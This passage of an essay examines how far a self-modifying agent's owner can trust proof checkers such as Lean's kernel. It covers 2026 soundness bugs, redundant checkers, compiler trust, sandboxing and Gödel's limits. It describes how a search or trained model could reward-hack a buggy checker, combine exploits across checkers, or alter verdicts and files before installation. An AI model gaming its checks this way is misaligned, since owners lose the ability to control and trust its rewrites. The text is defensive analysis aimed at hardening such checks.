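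Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had just become available. The third main checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for declared types was a translation of the kernel's.

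The bad declaration could reach the kernel only through metaprogramming, in which a program generates Lean code. Lean's ordinary front end, which translates what a person types into the kernel's language, would have caught it. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write compiled proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations without help. Similarly, the recipient in Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code can't rely on any tool that the code's author controls.

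### The errors found with OpenAI's help

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura reported on 1 August that they had fixed all the mistakes it found, and that nanoda had caught every one. He lists six fixes. In Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026, the developers classify three as fixes for soundness bugs and one as a fix for a possible soundness bug. The other two mistakes had no known effect on soundness. Only one of the six could have affected someone who used comparator without a second checker.

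Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe two more soundness bugs in the kernel, and also problems in the memory handling and arithmetic software that the kernel runs on.

The first bug concerned the kernel's record of earlier comparisons. To check a proof, the kernel repeatedly tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never matches unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to match equal ones. To save time, the kernel also combined earlier matches, so that after matching a with b and b with c, it would match a with c. It could therefore fail to match a with c at first and then match them later. Selsam reported the bug using OpenAI's internal models, and an OpenAI agent produced two exploits from it, both of which Nanoda rejected.

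The second bug was in the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition. The kernel needs this test because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, but not any two numbers. When the test could not determine the answer, it returned "no" instead of reporting an error. This made a proof of False possible, and nanoda accepted that proof too. The developers had to fix the bug in two places because another part of the kernel contained a copy of the test.

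| Release with the fix | Error in Lean's official kernel | What nanoda did with the invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | It skipped part of a type declaration | A week-old version accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug |
| 10 August | Six mistakes found with OpenAI's help, including at least three soundness bugs | Rejected all of them |
| 21 August | Whether it matched two expressions could depend on earlier comparisons | Rejected both |
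| 21 August | It treated "cannot tell" as "not a proposition" | Accepted the proof |

De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about the hunt for kernel bugs. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers and a command that runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

### Why search changes the risk

An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger a bug in the checker. Most of the bugs found in the summer of 2026 required declarations that nobody would write by accident.

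A system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something will find a bug in the checker if exploiting the bug is easier than finding a real proof.

The Gödel machine's search makes this comparison easy to calculate. If the machine's language has only two instructions, each extra bit of length halves a proof technique's share of the time. A technique of length l that needs f steps then finishes in the first phase i for which

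$$i \ge l + \log_2 f$$

Suppose that a bug in the `apply-rule` instruction lets a technique of 40 bits derive a target theorem, while the shortest valid technique has 240 bits. Both need 1,024 steps, which is $2^{10}$, so the exploit finishes in phase 50 and the valid technique would finish in phase 250. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so the machine reaches the exploit about $2^{200}$ times sooner, or roughly $10^{60}$ times. At a billion steps a second, it would find the exploit in less than a month and the valid proof in about $10^{59}$ years.

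Running time matters far less than length. If the exploit needed a million times as many steps as the honest technique, it would finish about 20 phases later than before, but still 180 phases ahead.

The length of the exploit also hardly depends on the theorem. Once a technique has derived False, it can derive any target theorem in a few more steps. A technique that doesn't use an exploit usually has to be longer for a harder theorem. The proof for the spending cap is a short induction, so a search might well find it before any exploit. A proof that a new way of planning will increase the agent's rewards could be much longer. A search is therefore most likely to find an exploit first when the proposed change is ambitious. If the theorem is false and the logic is sound, the theorem has no valid proof, so only an exploit can succeed.

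An exploit would also affect which replacement program the machine installs. Because a proof of False can be used to justify any replacement, the searcher would, other things equal, first reach the shortest combination of exploit and replacement. That replacement might be a few meaningless bits.

These figures don't apply directly to modern AI systems, which do not try programs in order of length, but training can produce a similar effect. If developers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its proof, and one attempt happens to pass because of a bug in the checker, training makes similar attempts more likely. The model does not have to identify the invalid step for this to happen.

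### Whether AI systems exploit such errors unprompted

Lean's developers differ on how far AI systems have already exploited errors in a checker without being asked to. In March 2026, de Moura treated this as a real danger. Breitner wrote on 3 December that the concern was theoretical. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which someone made an agent look sneaky.

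The Collatz case doesn't settle the matter, because de Moura does not report what Kumar asked the AI to do. In May 2025, Jason Rute (2025) discussed an earlier case, involving a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the Lean community's forum. He blamed the researchers for trusting Lean's front end too much. He also pointed out that nobody in the discussion had seen the model's reasoning, and that the model may have treated the faulty step as legitimate. That December, Rute wrote that AI systems had rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look believable, but that this could become more common.

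Breitner and de Moura may partly be answering different questions. Breitner's remark is about agents that try to exploit bugs, which suggests intention, whereas DeepSeek's model could have produced an invalid proof without intending to cheat. Both cases are equally bad for an owner deciding whether to install a rewrite, so the lack of deliberate attempts is only partly reassuring. It does suggest that a valid proof is still often easier to find than one that exploits a bug, at least for the theorems that people have given these systems so far.

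A proof checker's acceptance still has value despite the errors of 2026. In his post for Xena, Buzzard rejects both the conclusion that it is worthless and the conclusion that anything with Lean code is certainly correct. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which came with Lean code. A proof checker catches ordinary mistakes like that one very reliably.

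### Has a second checker ever helped?

Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several programs, in the hope that they will not all have the same bug. But on 30 July, five days after Kumar published the disproof, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared stored proof objects to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, but that also fails to start.

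Two days afterwards, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the later errors. This is good evidence that a second checker can stop people from exploiting bugs in the official kernel. But these bugs were found by an AI system that was looking for them, whereas Paulson seems to have had in mind bugs discovered when two checkers disagree about a proof that someone is relying on. The bug about propositions came three weeks later and got past nanoda as well.

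Based on the summer's record, a second checker would have blocked most, but not all, of the known invalid proofs. It would have blocked the Collatz disproof if the user had installed the latest version.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers in other fields have tested the idea behind a second checker more thoroughly. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the proposal dates from 1978, but its cost limited it mostly to safety-critical systems. The method relies on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Under that assumption, if two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, both should fail on only one in a million.

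Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote programs for a simple anti-missile system that had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. They sent their questions by email so that nobody would get extra hints in conversation. Each program also had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

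This produced 27 versions, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million more random tests. They compared every result with the output of a program that had already been through several million tests. Of the students' programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. But on some tests, eight versions failed.

Eight failures on one test would be extremely unlikely if the versions failed independently. Suppose every version had failed on a full 1% of the tests, which is worse than any of them did. The expected number of tests with at least eight failures would then be no more than about

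$$10^6 \times \binom{27}{8} \times 0.01^8 \approx 0.0002$$

An experimenter would have to repeat the whole experiment thousands of times to expect even one such test.

Knight and Leveson suggest that people tend to make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem, even when they work separately. When they asked the students in their experiment which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

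In a later paper, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams develop their software would do little to prevent shared failures. This matters now that AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program. If one AI model writes five checkers, all five may implement a difficult rule incorrectly in the same way, even if each is in a different programming language.

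Lean's bug involving propositions looks like the kind of shared failure that Knight and Leveson describe, because two checkers written by different people in different languages accepted the same invalid proof.

### Accidental and sought-out errors

A second checker adds less protection when it shares failures with the first. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in 1,000 invalid proofs of a certain kind. If their failures are independent, both accept one in a million. If the second checker accepts one in ten of the invalid proofs that the first accepts, both accept one in 10,000.

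| | One checker | Two checkers, independent failures | Two checkers, some shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one invalid proof gets through | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that at least one of 100,000 invalid proofs gets through | Almost 100% | 9.5% | 99.995% |

The first row covers accidental errors. Even with shared failures, a person who submits one mistaken proof is ten times less likely to get it past two checkers than past one. The second row covers a system that makes 100,000 different attempts and keeps whatever passes. With shared failures, the second checker barely changes the outcome, although it makes the search longer. With independent failures, it helps a great deal, but 10 million attempts would raise the 9.5% to 99.995%.

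The table assumes that the attempts are random. An agent that can test the two checkers separately may need far fewer. It might need about 1,000 attempts to find an error in the first checker and another 1,000 to find one in the second. If it can combine the two errors in a single proof, the total is about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. The Collatz disproof combined two errors in this way, whether by design or by luck. Even if the owner told the agent only whether both checkers accepted a proof, the agent could still test them separately if it had copies of them, and the code of Lean and nanoda is public.

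Bugs in different checkers can't always be combined in this way. A proof of a false theorem contains at least one invalid step, and every checker has to miss it for the proof to be accepted by all of them. If the first checker has a bug in one rule, the second will normally check that rule correctly and reject the proof. The Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine with a bug in another checker because the official kernel did not check part of the declaration at all, so that part could contain almost anything. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 also attribute the combination to the nature of this particular bug.

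Testing can't show that two checkers are as independent as an owner might want. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independent failures for software that must almost never fail. Measuring a joint failure rate of one in a trillion, for example, would take well over a trillion tests. Even then, the result would apply only to the kind of proof tested, and a search would look for other kinds.

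### Choosing and using several checkers

By December 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers for Lean, included 36 programs, some written in unusual languages such as COBOL and TeX. It runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven checkers accepted none of them, although some of these declined to process a few. The other nine accepted between one and six each. Six checkers accepted the same invalid proof, which tests how a checker handles nested types. Two pairs among the six have related names, so the six errors may come from fewer than six separate mistakes.

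A perfect score mostly shows that a checker avoids known errors. Anyone can download the tests, and the Arena encourages programmers to use them while developing a checker. Lean's developers also add tests for known bugs, including the Collatz bug.

Counting checkers is also misleading if some of them derive from others. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". The Collatz case confirmed this. An owner who had added only lean4lean would have gained no protection from that bug, even though lean4lean now rejects all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs. But Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug about propositions, which got past nanoda. An owner who required all three checkers to accept would probably have been safe from both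 bugs, if nanoda was up to date.

Requiring every checker to accept is a better rule here than a majority vote. Knight and Leveson mention two similar systems of their time. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. The spending agent would likewise keep the old routine and tell the owner whenever the checkers disagree.

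Under this rule, a single checker can block a rewrite by wrongly rejecting its proof. In the Arena, lean4lean wrongly rejects 7 of 150 valid proofs, though many of the tests are cases that rarely come up in practice. Computing time is a smaller problem. The Arena's estimates for checking Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, are 16 minutes with nanoda and about 34 with the official kernel. De Moura warns that the present method of exporting proofs to other checkers doesn't work for the very largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. A proof about a spending cap would be far smaller.

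Stored proofs also let an owner recheck earlier rewrites, an advantage that Paulson's comparison with a spare car leaves out. When the developers fix a bug in the checker, the owner can run the corrected version on every proof that the old one accepted. If a proof fails, the owner knows which rewrite to remove. Removing it would not undo any payments it had already made, and rechecking would be little help in a Gödel machine, where the rewrite might have replaced the checker.

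### Paulson's case for smaller kernels

Paulson's remedy is to put less in the kernel. He says that systems based on set theory or simple type theory assume only a few basic principles, while the kernels of Lean and Rocq have built-in rules for complicated things such as nested types or recursive functions. He notes that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from how its kernel handles recursive functions that use pattern matching.

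In the systems that Paulson prefers, programmers construct things such as recursive functions from basic principles. They first show that some quantity decreases with each call, then prove that a function with the required behaviour exists. The code that automates this work stays outside the kernel. Paulson admits that the work is extremely tedious. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and acknowledges that Isabelle, another proof assistant of this family, has had soundness bugs.

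The errors of 2026 support much of his argument. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested types, as were some of the mistakes found with OpenAI's help. Breitner thinks the theory behind nested types was always plausible, but agrees that implementing them involves complicated bookkeeping in which mistakes are more likely. A smaller kernel would have less of this bookkeeping, but it could still have other kinds of mistakes. The bug fixed on 22 July was a missing check for undefined variables, which a programmer could forget in a kernel of any size.

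Lean has since moved somewhat toward Paulson's approach, though it still stores proofs. In August, Breitner announced a tool that constructs an equivalent of any Lean type declaration from five very basic types and proves that the result follows the expected rules. The tool caught both exploits in which OpenAI's agent had used the kernel's record of earlier comparisons. Lean's developers are also simplifying the logic to make new checkers easier to write.

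## The compiler, runtime and hardware that run the checker

A checker can accept an invalid proof even if its source code contains no mistakes, because the processor runs machine instructions that a compiler translated from that code. These instructions use a runtime, which is a collection of ready-made routines. Lean's *Run-Time Code* explains that these routines handle jobs such as reserving memory. All of this depends on an operating system and a physical machine.

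### From a text file to "accepted"

Suppose the agent submits its running-total routine and the proof of the spending cap as a Lean file, and the owner checks the proof with nanoda, the separate checker in Rust. The file then goes through these steps:

1. Lean's front end translates the file into the kernel's language. Any tactics in the file run at this stage and produce the full proof.
2. An exporter writes the routine, the theorem, the proof and everything they depend on to a new file.
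3. Nanoda reads the new file and builds the corresponding expressions in its memory.
4. Nanoda determines which statement the proof proves and tests whether it is equal by definition to the theorem.
5. The processor stores the result of the test as a bit, and nanoda reports success if the bit has the right value.
6. The owner's installer reads the report and installs the routine.

A mistake in step 1 or 2 can't make an invalid proof valid. The programmer ammkrn explains in *Type Checking in Lean 4* that the owner doesn't need to trust even the exporter, because the checker examines the exporter's output and can display it for the owner to read. But from step 3 onwards, the owner relies on the Rust compiler, the operating system and the processor, and probably on a library for arithmetic with large whole numbers.

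ammkrn quotes a list of trusted parts by Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean. It includes the computer's firmware and the absence of cosmic rays that might disturb the output. Random faults like these are fairly easy to deal with. Most would crash the checker or turn a match into a mismatch, so the owner would wrongly keep the old routine. A fault in the final bit could turn a rejection into an acceptance, but the same fault is very unlikely to happen again if the owner repeats the check on another computer. A compiler error is more troublesome because it affects every computer that runs the same machine code.

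The owner also depends on a compiler after the check. The theorem is about the routine as written in the kernel's language, but machine code makes the payments. Lean's compiler translates the routine into C, and a C compiler translates that into machine code. A mistake in either translation could let payments exceed the cap even if the checker was right to accept the proof. Necula and Lee avoided this problem by having authors prove theorems about the machine code itself.

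### Fetzer's objection to program verification

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility", because programs run on physical machines. He held that proofs are conclusive only for abstract things such as algorithms, which are logical structures. He considered programs "causal models" of those structures, and a running program is part of a physical system. In his view, people can learn how physical systems behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.

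His main target was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written in 1969 that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text.

The article caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson of the N-version experiment, accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man. They wrote that he had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee, and that researchers had also applied formal verification to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that these are physical things too. He added that he did not consider verification useless, and objected only to the belief that it could guarantee performance.

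The accusation was only partly fair. McCarthy (1989), in *The very idea of program verification*, rejected Fetzer's conclusion but described the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test programs on cases. Paulson (2025) writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing completely, which is close to McCarthy's stated goal. But he also listed ways in which a verified program could fail, including a fault in the machine, an error in its manual and an incorrect compiler, so he was not promising certainty.

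Other critics accepted that verification is about physical computers but denied that this is a special problem. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* describes a reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who argued that a model detailed down to the logic gates leaves only a small gap between mathematics and machine. They said that denying the usefulness of such models would mean denying that physical science is possible. Barwise agreed that verification is applied mathematics and only as good as the fit between the model and the machine. He thought models of computers fit better than most because people design computers and know how they work, but he was much less confident about models of a computer's users and surroundings.

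Barwise's answer seems right, and it applies to the checker as well as to the program it checks. Whether a valid proof of the spending cap exists is a mathematical question, but the owner learns the answer from a physical machine, so the checker's report is evidence that such a proof exists. This evidence can be very strong, since processors rarely make mistakes, and testing the machine and the compiler can make it stronger. Paulson reports that the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with verified functions, still test the code they assume to be correct in their proofs, the system's speed, and whether its functions do what users expect.

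In his reply to the ten computer scientists, Fetzer mentioned cruise missiles that can reprogram themselves on the way to their targets. He said the only way to verify such programs would be to prove them correct as the missile writes them. A proof requirement could do this automatically, but the missile would have to carry a checker, which is itself a physical machine.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had already described how someone could deliberately make a compiler fail. His argument in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts from the fact that programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the existing version to compile the next one.

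Thompson gives a harmless example. In C, `\n` stands for a new line. To add `\v` for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11, a programmer first writes the number 11 in the new compiler's source code, because the existing compiler can't translate `\v`. After that version is compiled, the source code can use `\v` to define `\v`. Once the source is changed to do so, the number 11 no longer appears in it, but each compiler builds the number into the next.

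A compiler can pass on a malicious change in the same way. Thompson described one that would add a secret password to the Unix login program, and would also add the code that does this to every new version of itself. The source code of both programs would show no sign of these changes. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you" from untrusted code. He added that someone could hide a similar change in other programs that handle code, or in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect.

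Such a compiler could also turn a flawless proof checker into one that accepts certain invalid proofs. Reading the checker's source code wouldn't reveal the change, and neither would a proof that the source code is correct. An owner should therefore be careful about letting the agent modify the compiler that builds the checker, even if the agent can't modify the checker.

### Compiling with a second compiler

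Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect such a change. Suppose the owner has a compiler, A, and what is supposed to be its source code, S. The supplier says that it made A by compiling S with an earlier compiler built from the same source. The owner also needs a second compiler, T, from somewhere else. Wheeler's method has three steps:

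1. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A comparison after step 1 would be useless, because two untampered compilers usually produce different machine code from the same source. But different machine code can still do the same thing. In Wheeler's example, two C compilers translate a program that prints 2 + 2, and both versions print the same answer. Likewise, B and the supplier's earlier compiler should both do what S specifies. If they do, they will turn S into identical machine code, so C will match A. If A contains a hidden change that isn't in S, and T doesn't add the same change, C will differ from A.

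Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that, given certain assumptions, a match means that A corresponds to S, and applied the method to real compilers, including GCC. The main assumption is that nothing interferes with the result, whether in T, the test computers, the comparison program or the process of obtaining the files. The compiler that S describes must also always produce the same output from the same input. T may be slow and have few features, as long as it can compile S correctly.

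The method doesn't show that S itself is harmless, so someone still has to read it. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either, since Wheeler found that many organisations don't record enough about how they built a program to build an identical copy.

Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail together, which is a possible objection to this method. Wheeler replies that their programs had to handle widely varying inputs, whereas this test uses only one piece of source code. Two unrelated compilers are also very unlikely to acquire the same complicated, self-copying change by accident. This reply is convincing for deliberate changes, as long as nobody has tampered with both compilers. But Wheeler acknowledges that the test will miss an ordinary bug that makes both compilers translate S incorrectly in the same way.

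In a mailing-list exchange about Wheeler's work, Evron (2009) pointed out that one could ask the same question about every part the compiler depends on, until one has to take something on faith. Wheeler answered that "compiler" can include some of those parts, so the test can cover them too. The owner still has to trust the equipment that runs the test.

### A verified zip library

Two cases from 2026 show how faults outside Lean's kernel can matter. The first involved lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip and proved it correct. One of its main theorems states that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original data.

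In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, had a Claude agent look for bugs in lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes the experiment. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent then used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it misbehaves. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library more than 105 million times.

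The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime. When a program requested an extremely large array, the computed size could wrap around to a small number, the same kind of mistake that Necula and Lee's arithmetic rule prevents. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and incoming data could overwrite other data in memory. The error affected every version of Lean up to that time.

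The agent also found that a misleading zip file could crash lean-zip by making it request far more memory than the computer had. The usual `unzip` program handles such files without crashing. lean-zip's code for reading zip archives used the content size stated in the file without comparing it with the file's actual size. The developers had proved no theorems about this code, so the library's specification didn't rule out the crash.

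Neither fault was in the kernel, and Gopinathan did not use either to get a false theorem accepted. The theorem about compression is still valid. An owner who exports a proof and checks it with nanoda depends on Rust's runtime for the verdict, not Lean's, so Gopinathan's statement that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct is too broad. The compiled zip library does depend on Lean's runtime, however many checkers have accepted its proofs.

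### A tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits describes a fault it found that made Lean appear to accept a false proof. The compiled code for a function that extracts part of a string didn't match the function's logical definition in Lean. When the requested part starts far beyond the end of the string, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string.

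This mattered because Lean has a feature called native evaluation, which lets a proof run compiled code and add the answer as an axiom when a long calculation would be slow in the kernel. Trail of Bits proved by the ordinary method that a piece of text was empty, then used native evaluation to prove that the same text contained words. This contradiction let them prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor showed its usual tick marks.

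Trail of Bits stress that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel, which correctly derived a conclusion from a false axiom. The list of axioms that Lean prints for the theorem included the false one, so an owner who allowed only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. According to the Lean Language Reference, separate checkers can't check proofs that use native evaluation, because they don't have access to Lean's compiler. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem within hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

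Native evaluation resembles the Gödel machine's `state2theorem` instruction, which also turns something the computer has produced into a theorem. Lean at least labels such results as axioms, so the owner can refuse them.

The same mismatch could cause trouble even without native evaluation. Suppose a payment routine used this function to read the amount from a request. The agent could prove the cap for the logical definition using only the standard axioms, and every checker could correctly accept the proof. The compiled routine might still read a different amount and overspend.

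### Why the checker needs its own process

Operating systems divide running programs into processes, each with its own memory. One process normally can't write to another's memory, but within a process there is usually no such barrier. In Lean, the tactics in a proof file are programs. If they run in the same process as the kernel, a malicious tactic may be able to change the kernel's memory, including its record of accepted theorems.

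Lean's developers don't try to defend the kernel in this situation. In 2023, Sebastian Ullrich, one of them, said that running such programs in the same process as the system is "inherently problematic for absolute soundness" and recommended external checkers.

Their solution is to run the untrusted code elsewhere and pass on only data. Lean's *Comparator* describes how the comparison tool processes the agent's file in a sandbox that can write to very few places, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, the tool compares the agent's theorem with the owner's, checks the axioms, and gives the exported proof to the kernel, in a process that has never run the agent's code. The tool also avoids loading Lean's compiled proof files, because Lean copies these straight into memory, where a badly formed file could do damage.

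The tool's instructions warn the owner against compiling the agent's file beforehand, because the agent's code could then alter the owner's theorem. They also advise against running the tool from a privileged account. The sandbox depends on the operating system and the hardware, and it has a known weakness that the recommended command works around.

In October 2026, de Moura said that Lean's most thorough checking command also runs a version of the official kernel designed to stop when its memory becomes corrupted, instead of continuing and perhaps giving a wrong answer.

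The same reasoning applies to an agent that keeps a checker in its own memory:

| Where the checker runs | What protects it from the agent | How the protection could fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | Only the agent's own code | Any write to the wrong part of memory could change the verdict |
| In another process on the same computer | The operating system and a sandbox | The agent has administrator rights, or the sandbox has a flaw |
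| On another computer that receives only proof files | The agent can't write to that computer's memory | A badly formed file triggers a bug in the program that reads it |

If the checker runs in the agent's own process, the agent's code can get a bad rewrite approved without an invalid proof, by changing the verdict, the list of axioms or the theorem. This could happen without any intention to cheat, for example if there is a memory error like the one in Lean's runtime, or if the agent edits the checker's stored results to save time. Proving the checker's source code correct wouldn't prevent this, because the proof would assume that nothing else changes the checker's memory.

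The checker is best run on a separate computer if the agent can do serious damage. That computer should send the verdict directly to the installer, because the agent could alter the verdict if it carried the message. A Gödel machine has no separate computer to check its proofs, whatever its hardware axioms assume about its processor.

### Between checking and installing

Even a perfect check is useless if the owner installs something other than what was checked. In the simplest case, the agent's file changes after the checker accepts it but before the installer opens it. The owner can prevent this by first copying the file to a place where the agent can't write, and using only that copy for checking, compiling and installing.

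Someone could also replace the compiled program before the owner installs it. Wheeler notes that the owner can detect this by compiling the source code again and comparing the results, as long as the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. The agent shouldn't compile its routine itself, because the checker can't verify what the agent's compiler did.

Even a program compiled from the right file may run code that the proof doesn't cover, because Lean lets programmers replace a function's logical definition with faster code when the program runs. The Lean Language Reference warns that proofs by native evaluation then depend on the two versions doing the same thing, and ammkrn includes such replacements among the things that users of compiled programs must trust. If the agent may add replacements, it can prove the cap for one routine and run another. The owner should either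 ban replacements in submitted code or demand a proof that both versions give the same results. A compiler with its own correctness proof, such as CakeML, can reduce the remaining risk.

The installed routine must also start with the right data. If its running total started at zero, an agent that had already spent 70 could spend 170 in all, as it could after the restart that erases past payments. The installer has to add up the past payments and give the new routine that total. It also has to block new payments during the switch, because any payment the old routine approved after the installer added up the total would not count towards the cap.

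## Proving the proof checker correct

Using several checkers makes a bug in one of them less likely to matter. An owner could also try to rule out such bugs by proving that a checker is correct. Breitner writes that, after the bugs of 2026, such a proof was clearly the real fix. But the proof also needs axioms and a program to check it.

### What the proof has to establish

A complete correctness proof for a checker has two parts. One is about the code. It shows that if the checker accepts a file as a proof of a theorem T, then T has a proof in the checker's formal system, L:

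$$\text{accept}(\text{file}, T) \;\Rightarrow\; L \vdash T$$

The other part is about the logic. It shows that whatever L proves is true in some model M:

$$L \vdash T \;\Rightarrow\; M \models T$$

A model is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. If the rules never lead from true statements to a false one, everything that L proves is true in the model. A statement and its negation can't both be true there, so L is consistent.

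The formal system about payments has a small model in which "request 7 is over the limit" and "the routine refuses request 7" are both true. Both axioms are true in this model, and modus ponens and conjunction derive only true statements from true ones. Nobody can derive "request 7 is not over the limit", because it is false in the model. The model shows that the axioms don't contradict one another, but not that they describe the owner's payments.

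The two parts rule out different faults, either of which can occur without the other. The proof about the code fails if someone has miscoded modus ponens, and the proof about the logic fails if the axioms contradict one another. De Moura describes the Collatz bug as an implementation bug, "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory".

Neither part guarantees that the checker accepts valid proofs. A program that rejects every file would have a very short correctness proof.

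### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

The part about the code describes how a program behaves, and is often provable from fairly weak axioms. The part about the logic implies that L is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits which systems can prove that.

Let F be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic. If numbers stand for statements and proofs, as in Harrison's Proves(m, n), the consistency of F becomes a statement about numbers:

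$$Con(F) \;\equiv\; \text{there is no } m \text{ such that } Proves(m, \text{“}0=1\text{”})$$

The theorem is that if F is consistent, F does not prove Con(F). Gödel constructed a statement G that F can prove equivalent to "G has no proof in F". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose F proves G. Some number m then stands for the proof. Checking m takes a finite calculation, so F can also prove that G has a proof.
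2. "G has a proof" is equivalent to the negation of G. F therefore proves both G and its negation, and is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F.
3. "G has no proof in F" is equivalent to G. The first two steps therefore show that Con(F) implies G.
4. The reasoning so far uses only elementary facts about numbers and proofs, so F can prove that Con(F) implies G.
5. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G by modus ponens. But a consistent F does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(F) either.

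Step 4 takes by far the most work to write out in full.

Another system may still prove that F is consistent, as set theory does for Peano arithmetic. The other system doesn't have to be stronger in every respect. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent from very weak axioms together with one form of induction that Peano arithmetic lacks. But Gödel's theorem applies to these systems too. At some point, people have to accept a set of axioms for a reason other than a consistency proof, such as a century of use without a contradiction.

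This is hardly a problem for a checker with a simple enough logic. Keel, which Cai and colleagues verified in Lean, deals with formulas about numbers of fixed size. A finite calculation can settle whether any values satisfy such a formula, so Lean's logic is more than strong enough to prove Keel's rules sound.

### Why an internal proof would persuade nobody

By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system F cannot prove its own consistency, Con(F), but such a proof would do little to justify trust in F anyway. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so someone who suspected F of being inconsistent would learn nothing from a proof of Con(F) in F. Running a checker on its own correctness proof has the same weakness, since a checker that accepts everything would accept that proof as well.

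The logician Dan Willard found consistent systems that prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them because they are too weak for its proof to work. They can handle subtraction and division, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product, and the usual reasoning about proofs as numbers relies on this. Some also prove only that a restricted kind of proof can't reach a contradiction. Willard's systems include their own consistency as an axiom, so proving it takes one line. Willard justifies the axiom with a separate argument, in ordinary mathematics, that adding it doesn't introduce a contradiction.

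These systems are interesting to logicians, but a system without ordinary multiplication is a poor basis for proving theorems about software.

### Consistency relative to set theory

Logicians usually settle for relative consistency proofs, which show that one system is consistent if another is. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014) gives such a proof for higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of the proof assistant HOL Light. The proof uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, to build a model of HOL.

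In HOL, every expression has a type, and the model turns each type into a set. The type of truth values becomes a set with two members, and the basic infinite type becomes a countably infinite set. The type of functions from A to B becomes the set of all functions between the corresponding sets. Hales then confirms that each of HOL's ten rules of logic and three axioms holds in the model. HOL defines "false" as "every statement is true". This does not hold in the model, so HOL can't prove it, which means that HOL is consistent if ZFC is.

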